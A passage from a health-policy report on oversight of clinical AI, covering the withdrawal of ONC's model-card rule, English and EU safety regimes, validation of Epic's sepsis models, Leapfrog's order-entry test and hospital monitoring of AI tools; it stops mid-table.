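ONC tried to fill part of this gap with its January 2024 certification rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-1). The rule covered software that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support decisions. C&M Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) quotes the full definition.

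From January 2025, a vendor that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis score, with its certified EHR had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, which ONC called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered. A hospital could look up who had built and funded the model, which patients it was meant for and whose records it was trained on. The hospital could also see how the developer had tested the model and planned to maintain it, how well it had performed, and what its known risks were. Vendors also had to apply risk management to these tools.

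People called the required disclosure a model card or, less formally, a nutrition label. It set no minimum for performance, so a vendor could publish poor figures and keep its certificate. The duty applied only to tools that the EHR vendor supplied, so it did not cover models that hospitals bought elsewhere or built themselves. It probably did not cover AI scribes that only drafted notes either, since the definition was limited to software that supports decisions.

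### The withdrawal of the rule

In late December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven others. One of the proposed revisions dropped the model cards. The final version, released on October 26, 2026, removes only 14 criteria, revises seven and keeps the other 39, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. ONC kept the requirements on usability and quality management but withdrew those on model cards and risk management, which end on December 28, 2026, just under two years after they began.

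ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients and that the cost of producing them discouraged investment. It also held that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues more generally that cheaper certification will bring in new vendors and give hospitals more choice.

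That argument has some weight in a market where one vendor's systems cover most hospital beds, because a small company must spread the cost of compliance over fewer sales. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors, welcomed the final rule overall but did not mention model cards in its statement.

The health department estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, the present value of about $108 million a year continuing indefinitely. The estimate covers the whole rule, so it does not show how much the model cards cost.

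A large majority of the public comments opposed dropping the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters said that ONC was counting the wrong readers. A hospital's purchasing and safety committees need information about a model's training data before they approve a tool, even if a doctor on a night shift has no time to study it. The committees can later compare what the vendor reported with what the tool does.

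The commenters' point undercuts ONC's main evidence, since low use at the bedside is weak evidence about use by committees. But their case would be stronger if hospitals with access to the cards had rejected poor tools or caught problems sooner, though two years was a short time to find out. ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. That is a fair description of the evidence, but it also applies to most of the remaining certification criteria.

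ONC's reliance on other regulators is the weaker part of its argument. The Cures Act excludes many decision support tools inside EHRs from FDA review. The anti-discrimination rule requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce bias in the tools they use, but hospitals now have less of the information they need to do this. The rule also does not cover a model that is equally inaccurate for everyone.

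Vendors still have one reason to disclose information, because staying outside the FDA's review requires them to give doctors enough to judge each recommendation. But a vendor that decides its product meets the conditions does not have to submit anything, so the FDA may never see that information unless it investigates.

Nonalgorithmic also cites WISeR, a Medicare pilot of AI in prior authorization. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human clinicians who reviewed the rest approved more than half of them, raising the approval rate to 84%. The vendors earn money partly from the savings on denials, and a label naming a tool's funders could reveal that kind of interest. But the example supports outside checking more than it supports the old rule, because HTI-1 covered tools inside certified EHRs, which these were not, and records of the reviews revealed the reversals.

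A hospital can still ask for the 31 items in its purchase contract, and Nonalgorithmic recommends asking for them with every model update too. Large health systems have the lawyers and bargaining power to do this, but a rural hospital that takes whatever AI comes with its EHR may not. The federal rule had given it the same information as everyone else.

ONC wants certification to concentrate on APIs, and its stated aims include helping them to "move beyond read-only interactions". If that happens, it will be easier for AI agents from many companies to change records and place orders, with no federal requirement that certified EHRs come with an explanation of the AI tools they include.

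Given these rules, most generative AI tools that US hospitals adopt before the end of 2028 will probably have neither FDA authorization nor a model card required by ONC. This forecast would be wrong if the FDA began requiring authorization for chatbots that advise doctors, and hospitals kept buying those chatbots. It would also be wrong if ONC or Congress restored a disclosure requirement and extended it to AI scribes.

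### England's two standards and the EU AI Act

England requires safety work from both the companies that make health software, under the standard DCB0129, and the hospitals and other providers that use it, under DCB0160. Both standards cover health IT generally, including products that are not medical devices and do not contain AI.

Each party appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, and keeps a log of what could go wrong, how likely and serious each hazard is, and what the party has done to reduce the risk. Each then writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a scribe, the manufacturer might record that the software can omit a drug allergy and require doctors to confirm allergies separately. A hospital that plans to use the scribe on ward rounds would add the risk that the software mixes up speakers.

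This method addresses the failures that hurt patients more directly than US certification does. A safety officer who asked what happens to an order that the software cannot deliver would have had a good chance of finding the VA's unknown queue, which other users already knew about. But the method depends on someone thinking of the hazard. The manufacturer also writes its own safety case, and no outside body has to approve it before sale, so a careless company can produce a poor one. American hospitals have no equivalent national duty, although accreditors and payers could create one.

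England also differs from the United States in which products it treats as medical devices. In its April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, NHS England treated products that summarize a conversation as likely medical devices, and told suppliers and providers to meet the two standards. A scribe that probably needs no FDA review in the United States may therefore need to be registered as a device before it can be sold in England.

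The European Union relies more on outside assessment. Under its medical device law, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs review by an independent body, even if a doctor can check its reasoning. The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI. Developers must manage risks throughout a system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical records, design for human oversight and show adequate accuracy. Organizations that use the AI must follow its instructions, assign trained people to oversee it and monitor its operation.

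These duties are not yet in force. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the act lists, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Hospitals in Europe are adopting AI in the meantime, as American hospitals adopted EHRs before the rules on information blocking took effect. But a European sepsis score already needs a device review, so the delay only postpones a second layer of checks. A general-purpose chatbot that a doctor consults on a phone may have neither, because its maker can say that it does not offer the product for medical use.

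## Validation in the hospital that will use the tool

Many AI tools reach hospitals without FDA review or a required model card, so a hospital's own test may be the first independent one. Local validation means testing a tool on the patients and workflow of the hospital that will use it. The result applies only to that hospital, and another hospital with the same product may get a different one, whereas certification gives every customer the same result.

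### Why one tool performs differently in two hospitals

A sepsis score relies on signs such as fever and a fast pulse. In a hospital with many cancer patients, other illnesses often cause the same signs, so the score is worse at identifying patients with sepsis. A model that learned to recognize sepsis from billing records also reflects how the hospitals in its training data billed, and another hospital may bill for sepsis more or less readily.

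A score can use only the data staff have already entered, so a hospital's workflow affects how soon the score has the data it needs. If one hospital runs a blood count within an hour of a patient's arrival and another takes three hours, the same patient's score will include the result two hours later at the second hospital, by which time a correct warning may be too late to help.

### The Epic sepsis model

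Epic built its first sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The software gave each patient a score every 15 minutes.

Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen one without it. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

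In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at their own medical center. They found an AUROC of 0.63. They also counted what would have happened if the hospital had sent an alert at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range:

| Hospital stays | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 38,455 |
| With sepsis | 2,552 |
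| With an alert | 6,971 |
| With an alert and sepsis | 843 |
| With an alert and sepsis, but no timely antibiotics | 183 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. In 660 of the 843 cases it caught, the patient received antibiotics on time. An alert might have helped the other 183 patients, or one for every 38 stays flagged.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh gave two reasons for the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict cases that doctors had already recognized.

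A study supports the second explanation. When researchers used only data from before patients had tests or treatment, the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing* (2024).

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. It said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* also reports Epic's statement that the model would probably have caught 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the test lacked "the required validation, analysis, and tuning that organizations need to do before deployment".

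The argument about thresholds is weak because an AUROC covers every possible threshold, so choosing a different one could not have raised the 0.63. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds it already missed.

Epic was right that hospitals should validate and tune a model before using it. But this defense made the model's safety depend on work by hundreds of customers, and Epic's statement gave no evidence that they had done it.

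Later research confirmed that the model's performance depended on the hospital. In a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several chronic conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites published AUROCs for the first model ranging from 0.47 to 0.83.

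### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and released it in 2022. Each customer can train the model on records of its own past patients before go-live. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained it on their own records. The table compares the four systems at the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

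| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Score needed | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new model beat the old one at every site. When both models detected the same share of cases, 7% to 14% of the old model's alerts were correct. The new model also usually warned doctors before they ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, with a median lead of 1.4 to 7.1 hours depending on the site.

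The threshold score that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more cases than Emory did, even though both used the same product and had trained it locally.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. When they are included, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases in time.

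The results may still overstate the model's performance, because the hospitals were already using its alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change after go-live, which suggests this effect was small.

Despite the 2021 results, more than 100 organizations were still using the original model in August 2025, while 95 were using the new version.

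### How rarity lowers the share of true alerts

Suppose a score flags 60% of patients who will develop sepsis and 5% of those who will not, which is close to the new model's rates at Emory and MetroHealth. The table shows how the results for 10,000 patients change if these rates stay the same but sepsis is rarer.

| Patients with sepsis | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
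|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (6%) | 360 | 470 | 43% |
| 200 (2%) | 120 | 490 | 20% |
| 100 (1%) | 60 | 495 | 11% |

The number of false alerts hardly changes, because nearly all patients in every row are free of sepsis. True alerts fall in proportion to the number of cases. Nurses at the hospital in the last row would check nine patients to find one with sepsis, compared with two or three in the first row.

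*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. The new Epic model's AUROC was 0.88 at the system's academic hospitals and 0.89 at its two critical access hospitals. But at the critical access hospitals, sepsis was less than a quarter as common, and the model's precision averaged over all thresholds was half as high.

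MetroHealth's sepsis rate was less than half Michigan's, but a larger share of its alerts were correct, probably because its patients were less seriously ill and those with sepsis stood out more clearly. A hospital therefore cannot work out its false alarm rate from its sepsis rate and the vendor's AUROC alone.

The measured accuracy of a sepsis model also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues used three standard definitions. At one threshold, the model flagged 21% of encounters. Of those alerts, 11.4% were correct under the research definition Epic had used for training, but only 5.9% were correct under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition. A hospital that picks its definition after seeing the results can nearly double the share of alerts that appear correct.

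### A test of installed order entry

Hospitals already have a working example of local validation from the EHR era. The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that rates hospital safety on behalf of employers and other purchasers of care, runs a yearly test of computerized order entry. Each hospital takes the test on the EHR its own doctors use:

1. The hospital downloads 10 to 14 fictional patients, with their ages, diagnoses, allergies and laboratory results, and admits them in its EHR.
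2. A clinician enters a set of test orders, many of them drawn from cases in which real patients were injured or died.
3. The clinician records each warning or block that appears.
4. The hospital reports the responses and immediately gets a score, the percentage of dangerous orders that its system caught.

The set also includes harmless orders, so a hospital can't score well by switching on warnings for everything. Leapfrog draws each hospital's questions from a larger pool, which makes the test much harder to game than one based on 16 published codes, as in the eClinicalWorks case. Most hospitals finish in two to three hours, and the limit is six.

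Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, followed the scores for a decade:

| Average score | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks, such as a drug's effect on an existing illness | 29.6% | 46.1% |

The number of hospitals taking the test rose from 157 to 1,812, so the change may partly reflect which hospitals participated. EHR vendor explained only about 10% of the variation in scores, and each of the nine leading vendors had at least one customer with a perfect score.

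Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, gave the same test to Medi-Span, a database that many hospitals use to generate drug warnings. With every warning switched on, it scored 94%. Hospitals using it averaged 65.7% in 2018, with scores from 24% to 100%. These hospitals caught an average of 81% of the orders that could have killed a patient, while Medi-Span with every warning on caught all of them.

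Two of the researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, and that company benefits if hospitals' settings are blamed. The 94% is also an unrealistic target, because doctors would ignore a system that showed every possible warning. The hospitals did better than the product in one category, catching 95% of drugs ordered by the wrong route, compared with the product's 50%. Many hospitals remove the dangerous option, and some, for example, let doctors order the cancer drug vincristine only for injection into a vein, because injecting it into the spine can kill.

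In 2024, scores ranged from 26% to 89% across 16 hospitals in one health system, even though they all used the same EHR and drug database. One hospital's score is therefore a poor predictor of the scores at others in the same system.

Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* reports that the share of hospitals meeting its standard for computerized drug ordering rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025. Leapfrog's *Factsheet* (2026) says that a hospital must enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders by computer and catch at least 60% of common serious errors to meet the standard. A hospital can therefore pass while missing up to 40% of these errors. Participation is also voluntary, and Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group's latest safety grades have far fewer low scores* reports that the 2026 grades left out 450 hospitals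 that had not taken part in the last two surveys.

Hospitals with better scores do seem to provide safer care. Co and colleagues cite a study in which preventable drug injuries were 43% lower for every 5% rise in score. At that rate, a 25-point improvement would prevent 94% of those injuries, which is more than warnings alone could achieve. Hospitals that score well are probably more careful in other ways too.

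### A similar test for generative AI

Co and colleagues recommend testing AI for medication orders in the same way, at least once a year. Generative AI also needs such a test because a vendor's own test does not cover prompts that a hospital writes later. Among hospitals using generative AI in 2025, 29% reported developing some of it themselves, which Richwine and colleagues think mostly means adapting commercial models, for example by writing prompts.

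The design below is an inference from the Leapfrog test and from the errors that earlier studies found. To test an ambient scribe, the hospital would replace the fictional patients with recorded visits played by actors. In one, the patient might mention a penicillin allergy in passing, correct the dose of a blood pressure drug and let a daughter answer a question. The hospital would play the recording through its own scribe, with its own templates and prompts. A clinician would then check the draft note against a list of facts that must appear and a list of things that nobody said.

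Each recording would need several runs, because a scribe's errors vary from run to run. If an error appears in 10% of drafts, 29 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Testing an AI agent would require following each order to its destination. For a laboratory order, a tester would confirm that the laboratory had received the request, not just that the agent had reported sending it. This check would have exposed the VA's unknown queue.

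Hospitals could also test the doctors who review the drafts by planting errors in notes about fictional patients and counting how many the doctors catch. The result would show how much protection a doctor's signature provides.

Scoring would take more work than in the Leapfrog test, where the clinician only has to note whether a warning appeared. At five minutes a draft, scoring ten drafts for each of twelve recordings would take a clinician ten hours, which is still less than two working days for a tool that may write hundreds of notes a day.

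Most US hospitals probably won't be taking a shared test of this kind by the end of 2028, since the Leapfrog test took nine years to grow from 157 hospitals to 1,812. This forecast would be wrong if Leapfrog soon added generative AI to its annual survey, because almost 3,000 hospitals already take its order entry test.

### Four ways to test a tool

A simulation can show whether a tool handles known dangers. To find out how it performs on real patients, a hospital can use one of four methods, each shown here with a published example.

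| Method | Example | Time and scale |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on past records | Michigan's 2021 study of the Epic sepsis model | 38,455 stays over about ten months of records |
| Silent trial | Mass General Brigham's study of the revised model | 198,494 encounters over five and a half months |
| Staged rollout | UCSF's study of its AI scribe | 1,565 doctors over 28 months |
| Randomized rollout | Chin and colleagues' trial of chart summaries | 284 clinicians over 90 days |

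Testing on past records is the quickest form of validation because the patients have already been treated. Its main weakness is that a model can get information earlier than it would in practice. For example, a record may show a blood result under the hour when the nurse drew the sample, although the laboratory reported it two hours later.

In a silent trial, the tool runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its output. This solves the timing problem and prevents alerts from influencing diagnoses. At Mass General Brigham, staff matched the model's inputs to their own records and trained it on about 250,000 earlier encounters. The model then scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, and the EHR stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. The researchers checked their method of identifying sepsis cases by reading 35 patient records.

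The published accounts do not give budgets. If a six-month silent trial took a quarter of an analyst's time, at $150,000 a year, the labor would cost about $19,000. The delay may matter more than the money, because patients go without a useful tool for six months. A silent trial can also be impractical once a hospital relies on a model. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently because their hospitals needed the alerts for patient care.

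Small hospitals need longer to collect enough cases for validation. The two critical access hospitals at Mass General Brigham had 102 sepsis cases between them during the trial. One such hospital would need about 11 months to collect 100 cases, and a small independent hospital has no larger system to share the work with.

Testing a model on past records or in a silent trial can't show whether patients benefit, because nobody acts on the output. Measuring benefit requires a rollout with a comparison group. In a study that Dutta and colleagues discuss, the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from the first Epic model. But the alerts may have led doctors to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if no lives were saved. For example, if a hospital records 30 deaths among 200 sepsis patients one year and 30 among 300 the next, the death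 rate falls from 15% to 10%.

In a staged rollout, the hospital compares the units that already have the tool with those still waiting for it. This comparison can mislead if the most enthusiastic units go first, but the hospital can avoid that problem by choosing the order at random.

A randomized rollout, which assigns patients or clinicians by chance, gives the strongest evidence. Hospitals can run one as part of ordinary improvement work. Yasir Tarabichi, who co-wrote the 2026 sepsis study, had earlier led a randomized test of a sepsis warning in an emergency department as a quality improvement project.

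Such a trial can measure how quickly patients get antibiotics, but deaths are harder to study. Detecting a fall in sepsis deaths from 10% to 8% takes roughly 6,400 sepsis patients. The University of Michigan's hospital had 1,345 in four months, so it would need about 19 months to reach that number. Most hospitals are smaller and would have to pool their results.

### How many hospitals test their AI

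In the 2024 AHA IT survey, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI said they had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on their own data, and 74% had tested for bias. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports lower shares for hospitals that had tested all or most of their models: 70.7% for accuracy and 56.9% for bias, up from 62.6% and 45% in 2023.

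Asked about testing their models, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" for accuracy and 21% did for bias. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's technology, so these hospitals may not have tested their models, or may have no one who keeps track of the tests. About 3% of hospitals said they had tested none of their models for accuracy.

The answers are self-reported, and the survey has no question about what the testing involved. An afternoon spent checking a few dozen charts would count the same as a six-month silent trial. Data from anywhere in the hospital's health system also counts, so a hospital could answer yes because a sister hospital had run the test, even though the Leapfrog scores show how much such hospitals can differ. The 79% figure for reported checks after deployment comes from the same survey and has the same weaknesses.

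Hospitals with fewer resources test their predictive models less. The table gives the share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models in 2024.

| Hospitals compared | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| In a health system / independent | 76% / 41% | 62% / 31% |
| Leading EHR vendor / other vendors | 80% / 52% | 64% / 45% |
| Other hospitals / critical access | 74% / 59% | 60% / 47% |
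| Urban / rural | 75% / 60% | 61% / 50% |

The gap in accuracy testing between hospitals in health systems and independent hospitals is growing. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals testing AI for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% in health systems but fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. Independent hospitals are also less likely to use AI at all, so those that do are a select group.

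For-profit hospitals reported the most testing, at 83% for both accuracy and bias. The figures may match because large chains submit one set of answers for all their hospitals.

The survey asked about testing only for predictive models, so it does not show how many hospitals tested their scribes or chatbots, but Everson and colleagues found some reason for concern. About a third of hospitals with predictive AI did not routinely test for accuracy, test for bias or monitor their models after deployment, and 28% of that group were already using generative AI in 2024. Among hospitals that did all three, 40% were using generative AI and another 40% planned to start within a year.

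## Monitoring after deployment

Monitoring means measuring a tool's performance and harms while clinicians are using it, so that the hospital finds out when the results of testing before go-live no longer hold. Hospitals did little monitoring of EHRs, and the national body that might have helped them never opened. Most hospitals with predictive AI say they monitor it, but in the few detailed accounts, checks were occasional and someone noticed the faults by chance.

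### What a hospital can measure

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a 2026 review, lists about a dozen indicators that a hospital could track. They fall into four groups, shown here with examples for two tools.

| Measure | Sepsis score | Ambient scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Share of patients with no blood count when the score runs | Share of recordings with poor sound or several speakers |
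| Output quality | Share of alerts that turn out to be sepsis | Serious errors per 100 notes |
| Clinicians' responses | Share of alerts that nurses dismiss | How much of each draft doctors change |
| Patient outcomes | Time to antibiotics, deaths from sepsis | Wrong prescriptions traced to a note |

Software can automatically detect changes in input data within days, but those changes do not always make the tool worse. Clinicians' responses are also easy to collect but hard to interpret, since a doctor who changes nothing in a draft may have found it perfect or may not have read it. Patient outcomes matter most but take longest to measure. Detecting a two-point fall in sepsis deaths, for example, requires 6,400 patients. Output quality is therefore the most useful routine measure, though assessing it usually requires someone to read the output.

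### Why AI needs more monitoring than EHRs did

An allergy alert works the same way until someone edits its drug list or settings. A sepsis score depends on patterns in past patients' records, so it can lose accuracy when patients or hospital practice change, even if nobody changes the software. Developers call this drift. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) lists new treatment guidelines and new laboratory equipment among the causes.

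Some drift is harmless. One informatics specialist interviewed by Owens and colleagues said that predictions at their institution always drift, with the season and even within the week, so staff set thresholds and investigate only when a measure crosses one. Accuracy also varies. A COVID-19 model described in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* had an AUROC of about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, but it ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period, so a single yearly check could have overestimated or underestimated its overall accuracy.

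Vendors also replace the language models. When a vendor updates an EHR, it can list the functions it changed, and a hospital can retest those. A new language model may behave differently on any request, so the vendor cannot provide a comparable list.

A language model also does many jobs, so a hospital that checked only its summaries would learn little about its advice on doses. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring by capability instead of by task. For example, if one model writes discharge summaries, referral letters and handover notes, a fault in how it summarizes could affect all three, so an error in one would be a reason to check the others.

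### The safety system planned for EHRs

Soon after the HITECH Act passed, ONC asked the Institute of Medicine how to make health software safer. The Institute of Medicine's *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012) found that the country had no agreed measures of software safety, no central place to collect reports and no authority to learn from them. Its main proposals for fixing this were:

- Vendors would have to report deaths, serious injuries and unsafe conditions linked to their products, while clinicians and hospitals could report voluntarily and in confidence.
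- Congress would create an independent investigator modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. It would publish its findings but could not impose changes.
- The health department would try to ensure that vendors let customers share safety information, including screenshots.
- If these steps failed, the FDA would regulate EHRs. One committee member wanted strict device regulation immediately.

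Congress did not create the investigator, but in 2014 the FDA, ONC and the Federal Communications Commission proposed a milder alternative, a health IT safety center run jointly by government and industry. RTI International's *Health IT Safety Center Roadmap* (2015) estimated the full cost at $17.8 million to $20.6 million over five years, about 0.1% of the $21 billion that HITECH paid to acute care hospitals.

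The center would have been weak even with full funding, because limits on the federal agencies likely to pay for it would have barred it from investigating incidents, conducting surveillance or collecting data directly. It would have brought vendors, hospitals and patient groups together to study evidence that others had gathered and to share solutions.

Congress refused the $5 million that ONC requested to start the Health IT Safety Center. According to Health Data Management's *Lack of Funds from Congress Leaves Health IT Safety Center in Limbo*, the Congressional Research Service argued in a memo that the HITECH Act ruled out any regulatory role for the center, and that ONC needed Congress's explicit permission to run even a clearinghouse. Andrew Gettinger, the ONC official in charge, replied that the service had overlooked some of ONC's legal powers and that nobody had proposed a regulator.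 In a January 2016 presentation, Gettinger (2016) still called the project "prospective", and the center never opened.

The federal government paid for nearly every hospital to install an EHR without creating a body to count the resulting injuries. ONC's certification program did not fill this gap because its checks after installation were ineffective.

### Contracts that kept faults private

Some EHR contracts discouraged customers from describing faults they found. In 2015 Politico obtained 11 contracts between hospitals and major EHR vendors. Ten had clauses that could block disclosure of a great deal of information about the software, according to *Investigation reveals ‘gag clauses’ built into Epic, Cerner, Allscripts EHR contracts* in Becker's Hospital Review. Vendors said the clauses protected only their intellectual property and were rarely invoked.

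RealClearHealth's *Overcoming Contractual Barriers To EHR Research* (2015) disputes the term "gag clause". Lawyers who had negotiated hundreds of EHR contracts had seen none that barred criticism, only confidentiality and intellectual property terms that a critic could breach. Those terms could still hide a safety problem, because a doctor who may complain about a confusing menu but not publish a screenshot of it will find it hard to warn users at another hospital. In a 2018 survey, *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination*, 63% of respondents said they had no right to publish screenshots of their EHR for research.

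ONC restricted these clauses in 2020. Vendors of certified EHRs can no longer stop users from discussing usability, security or safety, and users may share the screenshots needed to explain a problem. The AMA's *Can physicians openly discuss EHR issues?* reports that 7.5% of papers on EHR usability and safety included screenshots after the change, compared with 7.6% before, although the share that would have benefited from them nearly doubled. Researchers may not have known about their new rights or may still have feared a dispute with the vendor.

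The 2020 rule is a condition of certification, so it probably does not bind a company that sells only an AI scribe or chatbot. Hospitals that buy from such companies would need to negotiate the right to publish errors.

### What hospitals do for AI now

In the 2024 AHA IT survey, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored models after deployment. Only 58% did so for all or most of their models, and 18% answered "don't know". According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, most of the hospitals that monitored had no way to detect drift continuously.

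Owens and colleagues' interviews with 21 specialists suggest what the survey answers may mean in practice. The chief medical informatics officer of a large academic center said the center had monitored nothing about five years earlier and had started by checking each model once a year. Another participant had worked at an institution where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured program, even at large academic institutions, though a sample this small could easily miss one.

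The specialists knew that models deteriorate. Owens and colleagues attribute the inaction partly to fear of falling behind other institutions and partly to the division of work, since clinicians, developers and IT staff can each assume that monitoring is someone else's job. They also suggest that hospitals have a motive not to monitor, because they may avoid liability for harm they never detect.

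The Mayo Clinic gives the most detailed account of a working program. Its radiology department runs 17 imaging algorithms that it built itself, with more than 10,000 runs a week. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe three layers of checks:

1. Every day, software emails IT staff when an algorithm crashes or uses too much memory, and users can report errors through the hospital's ordinary help desk.
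2. Every week, staff review charts of how often each algorithm ran, how often it failed and whether the incoming images had changed.
3. Every year, a review brings these data together with users' opinions.

The weekly counts showed that two algorithms had stopped running. In one case, the routing software no longer recognized a type of scan after its label changed. In the other, a change in the computer systems had cut off the images. Mayo retired that algorithm because a similar one was available. Neither algorithm had given a wrong answer, so nobody was likely to report an error.

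Mayo built much of this monitoring from general-purpose products such as Splunk, Tableau and Python, which many large hospitals already use. A small hospital could probably count how often its algorithms run with a spreadsheet if its vendor supplied the numbers. But run counts can't reveal an algorithm that runs on schedule and gives wrong answers, so Mayo depends on people who correct the output to catch those errors. Mayo released its first algorithm in 2019 but didn't begin serious monitoring until spring 2024.

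Monitoring of generative AI is less developed. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a system that combines scoring against a checklist, live feedback from clinicians, technical checks and cost tracking. It reports finding no earlier example that combined these methods with controlled experiments. It notes that a monitored rollout of an ambient scribe, covering 20 clinicians and 8,527 visits, measured documentation time and burnout but not whether the notes were accurate.

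Regulated products do not necessarily have better monitoring arrangements. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a review found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### Why voluntary reports are not enough

Reports from staff can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, has collected reports of faulty medical devices since 1972. In August 2026 it added a way to report errors by AI tools, including errors caught before they reached a patient. Its staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found and issue public hazard warnings. This comes close to part of what the Institute of Medicine proposed, but vendors have no duty to report to ECRI, and ECRI can't compel anyone to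 answer its questions.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly in charge of quality, safety or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small and self-selected to estimate a national rate. The share who were unsure is the more important result, because a hospital would expect people in these roles to know.

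Someone also has to suspect the software before reporting a problem with it. According to RTI International's roadmap, recognizing software's part in an incident takes technical expertise. A nurse who gives the wrong dose because of an error in an AI-drafted note may report a medication error without learning that the software caused it.

Reporting can dwindle quickly, as it did at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a Brussels hospital that built an assistant from an open language model, Qwen3, and placed it inside its Epic EHR. Doctors could ask it to find a test result, summarize a patient's history or draft part of a note, and could rate each answer with a click. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports the results.

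| | One-month pilot | Five months of routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 28 physicians | 1,028 physicians, nurses and students |
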